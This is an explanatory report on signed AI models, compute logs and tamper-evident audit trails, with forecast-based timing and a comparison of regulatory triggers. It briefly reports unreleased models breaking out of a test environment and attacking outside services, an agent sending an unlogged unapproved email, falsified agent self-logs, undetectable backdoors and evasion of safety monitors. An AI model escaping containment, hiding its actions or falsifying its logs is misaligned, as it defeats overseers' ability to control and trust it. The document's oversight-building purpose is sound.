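# Preparing signed AI models, compute logs and audit trails before dangerous capabilities arrive

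## What the three records are and why they might be needed early

An advanced AI model is a set of computer files, usually made by one company at great expense. Other companies and private users then copy the files, alter them or pay for access to them, often with no way to check who made them, what went into them or what happened to them afterwards. Three kinds of record could supply much of this information. A digital signature on the files lets a recipient check where they came from. A compute log lists the computing that went into making the model, and an audit trail lists who used it and what it did. Other industries have long kept comparable records. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) mentions more than 10,000 US regulations on how organisations store and manage data. For AI, people disagree mostly about timing. Some want to build and require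 the records before models gain the most dangerous abilities, while others would wait until it is clearer which abilities those will be.

### How a model comes about and changes hands

Developers build general-purpose models from many simple processing units joined in layers. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes. The finished weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has the files can run it. Making a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying one costs almost nothing.

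Deployment is when people start to use the model. Developers often keep the weights on servers they control and answer requests over the internet, but some publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release. In both cases, later versions usually follow. A derivative model is made by altering another, for example by training it further on medical notes, merging it with a second model or compressing it to run on cheaper chips. In 2025, when Google explained why it had helped write software for signing models, it described a usual route in which one team trains a large model, another adapts it to a task, and a third builds it into an application. The teams may belong to three different companies, and they pass the files along through repositories such as Hugging Face. Somebody with access at any handover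 can change the files, and nobody will find the change by reading through billions of numbers.

### The question each record answers

A signature on a model's weights, together with a statement of provenance, helps to show whether the model is the one its supplier says it is. The statement of provenance documents who made the model and which earlier model, data, code and training run it came from. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* gives the example of an auditor who certifies one model while the provider deploys another, and users cannot tell the difference.

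A compute log is evidence of how much computing went into a model. It lists which chips ran which workload, for how long and with how many FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations on a chip. The total matters because more computing has generally meant more capable models, and because computing is comparatively easy to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing, and its division between training and use, among the things outsiders can already verify or could soon, and adds that only a few companies have enough computing to matter. A developer's own unsupported total is weaker evidence because, as the Future of Life Institute argues, competition gives developers reasons to under-report how much training went into a model.

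An audit trail records who used a model and for what. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version was answering customers that day, what instructions it had, and who had approved it. In many companies they would have to search engineering logs, configuration files and email threads. An audit trail puts these facts into one time-ordered record. Ojewale and colleagues use the term for a record of the model's whole life, including its training data, test results and approvals. For most questions about misuse, it is enough to record who used the model, with what permission, and what the model did.

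### Digests, signatures, attestations and chained logs

If any of these records were stored as a plain text file, anyone with access could edit it without being noticed. A few computer security techniques make such edits detectable.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common function for this, produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line note or a terabyte of weights. Dang (2015) writes in *Secure Hash Standard* that digests are used to detect whether a message has changed since its digest was computed. If a single weight changes, the digest will almost certainly change too. According to NIST, the US standards institute, these functions also make it infeasible to find two different messages with the same digest. But a digest doesn't show who made it, so someone who replaces a file on a website can also replace the digest printed beside it.

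A digital signature identifies who signed a file. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out a scheme in which the signer has two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that is published. A program combines the private key with the file's digest to produce the signature. Anyone can then compute the digest afresh and use the public key to check that the signature matches it. Only the holder of the private key can sign, so the signer cannot easily deny the signature later, but these protections fail if someone steals the private key. Because a model normally comes as many files, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format that lists the digest of every file and puts one signature over the whole list. In practice, signing a model involves further steps, such as deciding who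 holds the keys.

A signature shows which file someone received, but not which file a remote server is running, and most people use AI only through remote servers. To check what a server is running, they need attestation, which is a signed statement, often produced by hardware, about what software or workload is running on a machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into roles. A component on the machine measures the software, typically by computing digests, and signs the result as evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with the values it expects. The party that wants to rely on the machine reads the verifier's result and decides whether to go ahead. In one of the document's examples, a manufacturer releases the key to an encrypted model only to a device that passes.

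The measuring component may sit in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can produce attestations and whose contents the chip's owner cannot read or alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022) defines such environments by their data integrity, data confidentiality and code integrity. The verifier still has to trust the lowest layer of the hardware, and therefore the company that made it.

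Logs pose a different problem because they grow all the time, and the person with most reason to alter one is often the person who keeps it. A tamper-evident log is one whose design lets others detect a later change or deletion. The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the digest of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented digests cut to four characters:

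| Entry | Event | Digest of the previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, Abel logs in | none | 4f1a |
| 2 | 09:05, Abel exports the patient list | 4f1a | c27e |
| 3 | 09:20, Abel logs out | c27e | 90b3 |

Suppose an administrator later edits entry 2 to say that Baker, not Abel, exported the list. The edited entry has a new digest, say 15d8. Entry 3 still contains c27e, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. The administrator can remove the mismatch by writing 15d8 into entry 3, but then entry 3's own digest is no longer 90b3. An outsider who kept a copy of 90b3 can detect the forgery, but if nobody kept one, the rewritten log passes every check.

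Because of that last possibility, *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents (models that act through software tools) may do, lets operators deposit the latest digest in an outside store. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that anyone relying on a log kept inside its operator's own domain must still trust the operator. Crosby and Wallach insist that tampering can't be detected unless someone examines the log, and they designed a tree-shaped log largely to make examination efficient. Proving that one event was in a log of 80 million took three kilobytes of data with their design, while a plain chain might need 800 megabytes.

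### One model from training run to answer

An imaginary developer trains a model called Alder on 10,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, and 60 days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the run takes roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. During the run, the compute log records which chips ran the workload, during which hours, and how many operations they performed. The developer also keeps a record of what else went into the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists items that a developer can record and tie to the finished model's digest, including the dataset versions, training scripts, software environment, random seeds, and start and end times.

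On the last day, the developer computes the digests of Alder's files and signs them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, so a signature made at publication gives less assurance than one made when training ends, though having both is better still. The chipmaker NVIDIA describes signing the models in its public catalogue just before publication.

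A medical software firm obtains Alder, checks the signature and trains the model further on clinical notes. This changes the digests of the altered weight files, so the developer's signature no longer matches them. The firm therefore signs the new model, Alder Clinic, under its own name, with a statement that identifies the original Alder as the parent by its digest. The firm also records the extra training in a compute log, which is much shorter than the log for the original Alder.

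A hospital rents the model Alder Clinic, which runs on the firm's server. The server checks the firm's signature before loading the files, and a trusted execution environment then issues an attestation that the machine is running files with the model's digest. A doctor asks the model to summarize a patient's visit and email the summary to a specialist. The audit trail records the doctor's account, the permission that covered the request, the model's digest, the time, the recipient and the action. The hospital's mail system, which the model does not control, makes its own record of the email.

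If the email turns out to contain somebody else's records, an investigator can trace it back from the mail system to the audit trail, then to the exact model, and then through two signatures to the original training run. Sharif has drafted a similar specification that runs from signed training data to a signature on each output. It is an individual proposal to the internet's main standards body and has no official standing there. Parts of the chain would be useful even if no large provider adopted all of it, but an investigator could trace an email only as far as the first missing link.

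### What the records cannot do

These records do not make Alder safe. A developer can honestly sign a dangerous model, log every operation in its training and keep a complete, accurate record of the harm it does. The Coalition for Secure AI says that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Tan and colleagues add that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor (harmful behaviour triggered by a rare input), because it may have been in the weights before anyone signed them. Google says its case for signing holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

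A verified log can look complete and still omit events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) separates integrity (nobody changed the entries) from completeness (every event has an entry) and proves that the first does not guarantee the second. The proof compares two histories with identical logs, one of which includes an additional email that an agent sent without approval and never logged. A reader who has only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and so can never soundly conclude that every email had approval. Zhao also cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. The log's hash chain revealed none of them, but a log kept outside the agent's software revealed all 28. For Alder Clinic, the mail system's separate entry may therefore be more useful than any cryptographic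 protection of the audit trail.

Most of this does not apply to open-weight models. A careful user can still check the signature to see where a downloaded model came from, but someone who runs the model on a private machine does not have to keep an audit trail.

### The case for acting early, and the main doubt

Work on the records has to start before the danger is plain, because nobody can later authenticate a record that nobody made at the time. How far ahead it has to start depends on how long each part takes to build. A developer could write up in 2029 how it trained a model in 2026 and sign the account, but the signature would prove only that the developer made that statement in 2029. Investigators might piece something together from electricity bills and purchase orders, but they could not recover which data went in or who gave which instruction. Zhao works through a small case in which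 a server's log for one hour disappears during a storage migration. The auditor cannot tell whether an email from that hour had approval, and the question stays open unless another record turns up. The same would hold for a model whose training run nobody logged, and that model may remain in use for years.

The main doubt about preparing early is that nobody knows which capability will matter, or when. Developers' safety policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could plausibly cause or enable severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives examples that include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Laws have to use something measurable, so they stand in for the threshold with a trigger, such as a number of FLOP, that switches duties on. Both require a guess about what is coming. Bengio and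 colleagues note that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that governments which act too early may entrench measures that do not work. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from public release, largely because of its skill at hacking. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the company had not explicitly trained for that skill, which came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Surprises like this are a stronger objection to fixing thresholds early than to keeping records early, because a signature or a usage log is useful whichever capability turns out to matter. They still complicate record-keeping, because somebody has to decide what goes into a compute log. A log that counted only a model's initial training would miss later training and extra computing at the time of use,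 which Bengio and colleagues describe as increasingly the source of improvements.

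## Working out when the work must start

Cryptographers have spent years preparing for large quantum computers, which would break the public-key cryptography that protects much of the internet's private traffic. Nobody knows when one will be built, and replacing the cryptography takes years, so the computer may arrive first. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, set out how to judge whether an organisation still has time to prepare, and with small changes the method works for records about AI models.

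### Mosca's inequality and its adaptation

Mosca's inequality compares three lengths of time. Let x be the number of years for which some data must stay secret, y the number of years an organisation needs to change its cryptography, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break its current cryptography. If x + y is greater than z, the organisation is already late, because an eavesdropper can copy encrypted data today and keep it until the computer exists. Suppose a clinic must keep patient files secret for 10 years, needs 5 years to change its systems, and has 12 years before the computer arrives. The last file it sends with the old encryption, in year 5, must stay secret until year 15. Anyone with the computer and a stored copy can read that file from year 12, so the clinic should have started three years ago.

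Suppose a model will cross the capability threshold T years from now, the relevant training begins A years before that, and the AI records take B years to build. The records have to work by the time training begins, T − A years from now, so work on them must start within T − A − B years.

Suppose a model will cross the threshold in 18 months, after six months of training. Training then begins 12 months from now. If the records take 36 months to build, the work should have started 24 months ago (18 − 6 − 36 = −24). Even if it starts today, developers will train models without trustworthy records for two years, from month 12 to month 36, and some of those models will stay in use afterwards. If the records take only nine months to build, the work can start up to three months from now (18 − 6 − 9 = 3).

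The right value of A depends on the record. A compute log has to start on the first day of training. Developers can sign a model once training ends, so A may be close to zero for signatures. An audit trail has to start when anyone first uses the model, including the developer's own staff, who often use it well before release. An audit trail that began at public release would have missed an incident in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recounts the incident.

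A can also be much longer than one training run. A model like Alder Clinic might cross a threshold after two weeks of extra training, but most of its ability came from Alder, so an investigator would want Alder's records too. If Alder's training began 18 months before the crossing, then A = 18, and with T = 18 and B = 9 the work should have started nine months ago.

### What the forecasts do to the answer

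Most of the late-2026 forecasts concern one threshold, AI that can take over AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes how automated researchers could make years of progress in months. If that happened, models might cross several other thresholds in quick succession.

For one milestone on this path, T may already have run out. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Roughly, the threshold is met when the company sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets a report by Cotra's colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.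 T ends when the threshold is crossed, which can happen before anyone agrees that it has.

The same METR report changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A model fitted to METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while simpler extrapolations run from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

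Two other dates fall a little later. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and had met its earlier goal of an automated research intern. Sentinel's weekly roundup of global risks, *Trump threatens to send troops to Nigeria and denies Venezuela attack plans* (2025), had listed that goal for September 2026, so by its own account OpenAI was on time.

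Companies have tended to set their targets a little too early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly the exception, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months. If the same ratio held for OpenAI's target, which is a crude assumption, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and September 2030.

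The table counts T in months from December 2026 and sets A at six. A negative number means the work is late by that many months.

| Forecast | T | Time left if B = 9 | Time left if B = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, fitted model, February 2027 | 2 | −13 | −40 |
| Lifland and colleagues, end of 2027 | 12 | −3 | −30 |
| OpenAI's target, March 2028 | 15 | 0 | −27 |
| Sentinel, taken as mid-2028 | 18 | 3 | −24 |
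| OpenAI's target, three times as far off | 45 | 30 | 3 |

A nine-month job is late only if the threshold arrives before March 2028, so the choice of forecast matters when planning one. It hardly matters for a three-year job, which is late unless the threshold is at least 42 months away, in June 2030 or later.

The forecasts have been unstable. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and were somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, the METR report showed a rate of acceleration that even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance. But the Institute for Progress noted that, as of August, independent benchmarking by the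 research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in capabilities, and that a simple METR forecast put the automation of over 99% of AI research tasks at 2032. In November, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected views ranging from a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months (the alignment researcher Paul Christiano) to superintelligence by 2030 (the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel), and included a section for the many sceptics.

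The middle of this spread is a poor planning date because it carries an even chance of being late. A planner who wants a four-in-five chance of being ready should pick the date by which there is only a one-in-five chance that the threshold has been reached. In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, that date falls before the end of 2027 even on the most cautious figure for AI that beats top experts.

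Other researchers think capability is the wrong thing to time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will be transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in capability does. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, T should perhaps be measured to the first serious harm rather than the first capable model, which would make it longer.

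That would help only up to a point. A criminal who rents a capable model does not have to wait for a hospital board to approve new software, so some misuse may follow capability quickly. The slow institutions in this account also include those that would write standards, pass laws and train auditors. If institutional delay adds a year to both T and B, the starting date does not change.

### Shortening the build

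Planners cannot do much about T, but they can shorten B by running tasks in parallel. B then depends on the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order. Suppose a developer needs three months to set up signing, six to log its computing and eight to build audit trails, after which an outside auditor needs one month to test all three. One team doing the jobs in turn would take 18 months, including the test. If T = 18 and A = 6, it would finish six months late. Three teams working at once would take nine months, eight for the audit trails and one for the test, and would finish three months early.

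Some tasks have to wait for others. An auditor can't test a log that doesn't exist, and a standards committee will write a better standard for compute logs once a few companies have kept some. But a government can hire and train inspectors while engineers are still building the systems, and a legislature can require record-keeping while technical bodies decide on the file format. Formal standards often take years, as does converting systems already in use, so the first usable record should not depend on either.

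The hardest part to speed up is hardware that lets someone who distrusts a company verify its compute log. The Institute for Progress lists four approaches, none of them mature: meters on data centres, secure mechanisms in chips, re-running a small sample of the work, and trusted AI inspectors that don't retain what they have seen. It recommends pursuing several approaches at once, with separate research programmes alongside a proposed industry and government consortium. Money alone won't make this quick, because by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on the problem, and the equipment they need is scarce. It is also expensive. One rack-scale system can cost over $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions.

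A large developer could plausibly finish the parts that need no new science within a year. It could sign weights at the end of training, using a format that is already published. It could keep the records from the software that assigns jobs to its chips and turn them into a compute log. It could build an audit trail for its own staff and agents before extending it to customers. It could also send a daily digest of the logs to somebody outside the company, which would take perhaps a week to set up. A year is an estimate, and a company with many old systems may well need longer.

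Such records would still depend on the developer entering them honestly, but the developer could not secretly rewrite them later, and investigators could compare them with other companies' logs. It makes sense to give the two jobs separate values of B, perhaps nine months for the developer's own sealed records and 36 months or more for proof that would satisfy a rival government, and not to delay the first job for the second.

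### The low-regret argument

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress responded in August with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which found real evidence that companies are automating their research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up capabilities or how dangerous it will be. It proposes that experts set thresholds for the riskiest research. A company that crossed one would face incentives to move its chips and staff to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely.

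Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, write that without preparation now "our preferred pacing strategy will be impossible to implement". This claim covers only their preferred form of pacing. Their full report allows that a government might enforce limits at home today with the threat of legal action, and that countries could police an agreement through large-scale inspections or by shutting down data centres. But nobody can yet limit only the dangerous workloads and prove to a distrustful rival that the limit holds. Trustworthy compute logs would be a large part of such proof. Given how immature the hardware is, this narrower claim seems right, though it supports building the logs more than it supports pacing. Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

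For that reason they choose policies that should be worth having even if pacing never happens. A measure has to pass five tests:

1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the danger never comes.
4. It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
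5. It does not set up a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

Signatures do well on nearly all of these tests. They are cheap, they hardly slow anyone down, and they reveal a swapped file whether or not any model ever becomes dangerous. Audit trails pass the third test for a similar reason, since a bank needs one to settle a dispute over a mortgage, but they are the most likely to fail the fifth because they show what named people asked for. Compute logs do better on the fifth test because they contain little about private individuals, but worse on the third, because a version strong enough to convince a rival has few uses if the danger never comes. A duty to log every small training run would fail the first test, while a duty that covered only the largest runs would probably pass. Leaving everything voluntary would do badly on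 the fourth test, because the careful companies would bear the burden alone.

### Objections to starting early

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. Both problems apply here. A law passed in 2027 that required one kind of data-centre meter might lock in the wrong device for a decade. But somebody will later have to convert every data centre that opens without a way to check its logs.

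In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up government capacity. They argue that waiting until the risks are unmistakable would probably end the chance of a proportionate response. The research organisation RAND takes a similar position in a strategy summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. It recommends spending money now to keep options open, including on ways to see how others use computing and to verify agreements. This answers much of Collingridge's point, since training an inspector or testing a prototype doesn't commit anyone to a particular rule. It works less well for the records themselves, because if no one has to keep a log, some developers will leave gaps that nobody can fill afterwards. A sensible compromise is to require the result (a complete log, with its digest held outside the company), leave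 the technique open, and give the rule an expiry date.

Others object to the expense. The Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, or $252 million over three years. If, for illustration, there were a 1% chance that the danger arrives and the preparation helps, the spending would break even by preventing $25.2 billion of harm, which is small for the kind of disaster that developers' policies describe. The $252 million covers far more than records, so it overstates their public cost, but it leaves out what companies would spend and the other work that scarce engineers would have to give up. Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks, and someone who agrees might spend the next million dollars there instead.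 Staging the spending would partly answer the objection. For instance, a funder who offers a prize for solving a well-specified verification problem pays only if somebody solves it.

The worry about misuse is harder to answer. A government with access to these records can use compute logs to learn a company's research plans and audit trails to learn what a journalist asked a chatbot. If the law let only signed models run, whoever approved the signing keys could shut out publishers of open-weight models. The Institute for Progress wrote its fifth test with such dangers in mind, yet its report proposes stationing government staff inside AI companies and giving more intelligence analysts access to raw intercepts about Chinese technology. The institute replies to critics that doing nothing may lead to worse, because if harm comes first, the public will demand action and politicians may adopt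 a measure as blunt as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres.

That is a fair point about timing, but it doesn't make any particular power safe. The design of the records can do more. If the developer keeps the logs and deposits only digests, an outsider can detect tampering without reading anyone's requests. The law can also allow access to the entries only after a specified kind of incident. But a later government could change that law and gain access to every entry still in storage. So the people who build an audit trail should decide at the start what to leave out and when to delete the rest.

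## Choosing what triggers stricter duties

Signing a model or keeping a log costs little enough that every serious developer could start now. Other duties are expensive or intrusive, such as paying outside experts to test each new model or storing users' queries for years. Governments will want to limit those duties to models that might cause severe harm, so they have to choose a trigger. The triggers under discussion are the FLOP used in training, the pretraining loss, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and the developer's size or spending. Another proposal would make developers wait a set time before using each more capable model to build the next one.

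The timing of a trigger matters more here than in most regulation. For example, if developers can measure a trigger only after training, it comes too late to make them log compute during training.

| Trigger | What it measures | When the developer knows it | Who can check it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Computing that went into the model | Roughly, before training starts | Anyone with a trustworthy compute log | Leave out later training, or learn from a bigger model's output |
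| Pretraining loss | How well the raw model predicts text | During pretraining | An auditor with the raw model and a secret sample of text | Spoil predictions that don't matter, or shift effort to later training |
| Dangerous-capability tests | What the finished model can do on chosen tasks | After training, sometimes weeks after | Testers with full access to the model | Test half-heartedly |
| Size or spending | The developer's means | Every year, from its accounts | Financial auditors | Let a partner pay for the chips |
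| Waiting period | Time since training ended | The day training ends | Someone who can see how staff use the model | Call the model unfinished, or advance in small steps |

### Training FLOP

Europe's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. Alder used about 2 × 10²⁵ in 60 days, so it would fall under the European rule but not the Californian one. Its developer would have to run the same chips for about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. Assuming an hour on one chip costs $2, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million.

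The main advantage of FLOP is that developers know the rough total before training starts, because they have to arrange for the chips in advance. The weakness is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year, as researchers find better methods. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and about a month later it will fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ as well.

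In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing earlier language models needed had halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold reduction each year. To estimate the rate for recent models, Epoch AI compares their capability scores with the computing used to build them, and attributes the gains that extra computing doesn't explain to better software. The result depends on which models are included, since one large, inefficient model makes later ones look efficient. In a LessWrong discussion that began in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 reduced computing needs about another threefold. The yearly rate may now be higher. If efficiency is improving twice as fast, in line with METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall progress, the gain would be threefold every six months, or ninefold a year.

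| Yearly fall in computing needed | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | Months until it is below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 |
| 5-fold | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 17 |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 |

The higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, already looks out of date. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN notes that the total includes training after pretraining. Nesov points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more, but a rule with 10²⁶ as its only test would have missed other frontier models in 2026. Outsiders had also estimated compute poorly, and Nesov had put one family of these models at about 3 × 10²⁶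 FLOP. Regulators need developers' logs to enforce a FLOP threshold because public estimates are too unreliable.

The rule also has to define which operations count toward a model's total. Chips work faster at lower precision. By Nesov's figures, Nvidia's next generation does 4.4 times as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so two training runs that cost the same can differ more than fourfold in FLOP. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model's own total would be low even though most of its ability came from the large model's training.

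The training total doesn't count computing done when the model is used. Suppose Alder needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A thousand copies that each write ten million tokens a day would use 2 × 10²¹ FLOP daily, a ten-thousandth of what training took. That much extra reasoning might well solve a problem that a single quick answer would not, without changing the training total.

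### Pretraining loss

Loss measures the result of the first stage of training (pretraining) rather than the inputs, so it automatically reflects better pretraining methods. For each token in a sample of text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, would be 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens.

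OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers compare and limit their models by this number. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also gives OpenAI's figures, which run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Developers would promise not to cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better, for example with a successor to the software that now checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki did not suggest where to set the first limit.

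On the day of the proposal, Manheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that companies divide text into tokens of different sizes. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. One developer's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, for a loss of 0.90 per token. The other's divides it into 1,300, for a loss of 0.69 per token, which is inside Pachocki's window. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would bind Anthropic sooner. OpenAI staff replied that they had made no specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. It is easy, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem. Manheim also complained that the company proposing a common rule should make it fair without waiting for rivals to ask.

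Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to unreleased models. Only its shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own text.

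Faisal gives the figures behind the first drawback. In those figures, capability means a score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the scores come from different test set-ups, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although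 a change in how OpenAI divides text may distort that comparison. Radar Digital also cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–25, with no matching jump in measured capability.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months. At any given loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the open-weight frontier. If the same pattern holds for the leading closed models, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially once a cap has pushed developers to look for gains elsewhere.

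Gaming the loss measure is a real problem, but perhaps a manageable one. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. Manheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but trivial to sabotage on a known dataset. An auditor could therefore test the model on several kinds of secret text written after its training. In Ivanov's data, losses on code, web pages and other text mostly rise and fall together, so a model that did unusually badly on one of them would stand out.

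A very low loss is therefore a good reason to add duties, but a high loss is no reason to excuse a developer from them. Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A low loss can also be seen before reinforcement learning begins, when a developer still has time to prepare tests and tighten access to the weights.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

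Kaplan would combine three measures rather than set a single limit on loss: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. Measurements like these come closest to what a regulator cares about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The testers measure how much more often the helped group succeeds.

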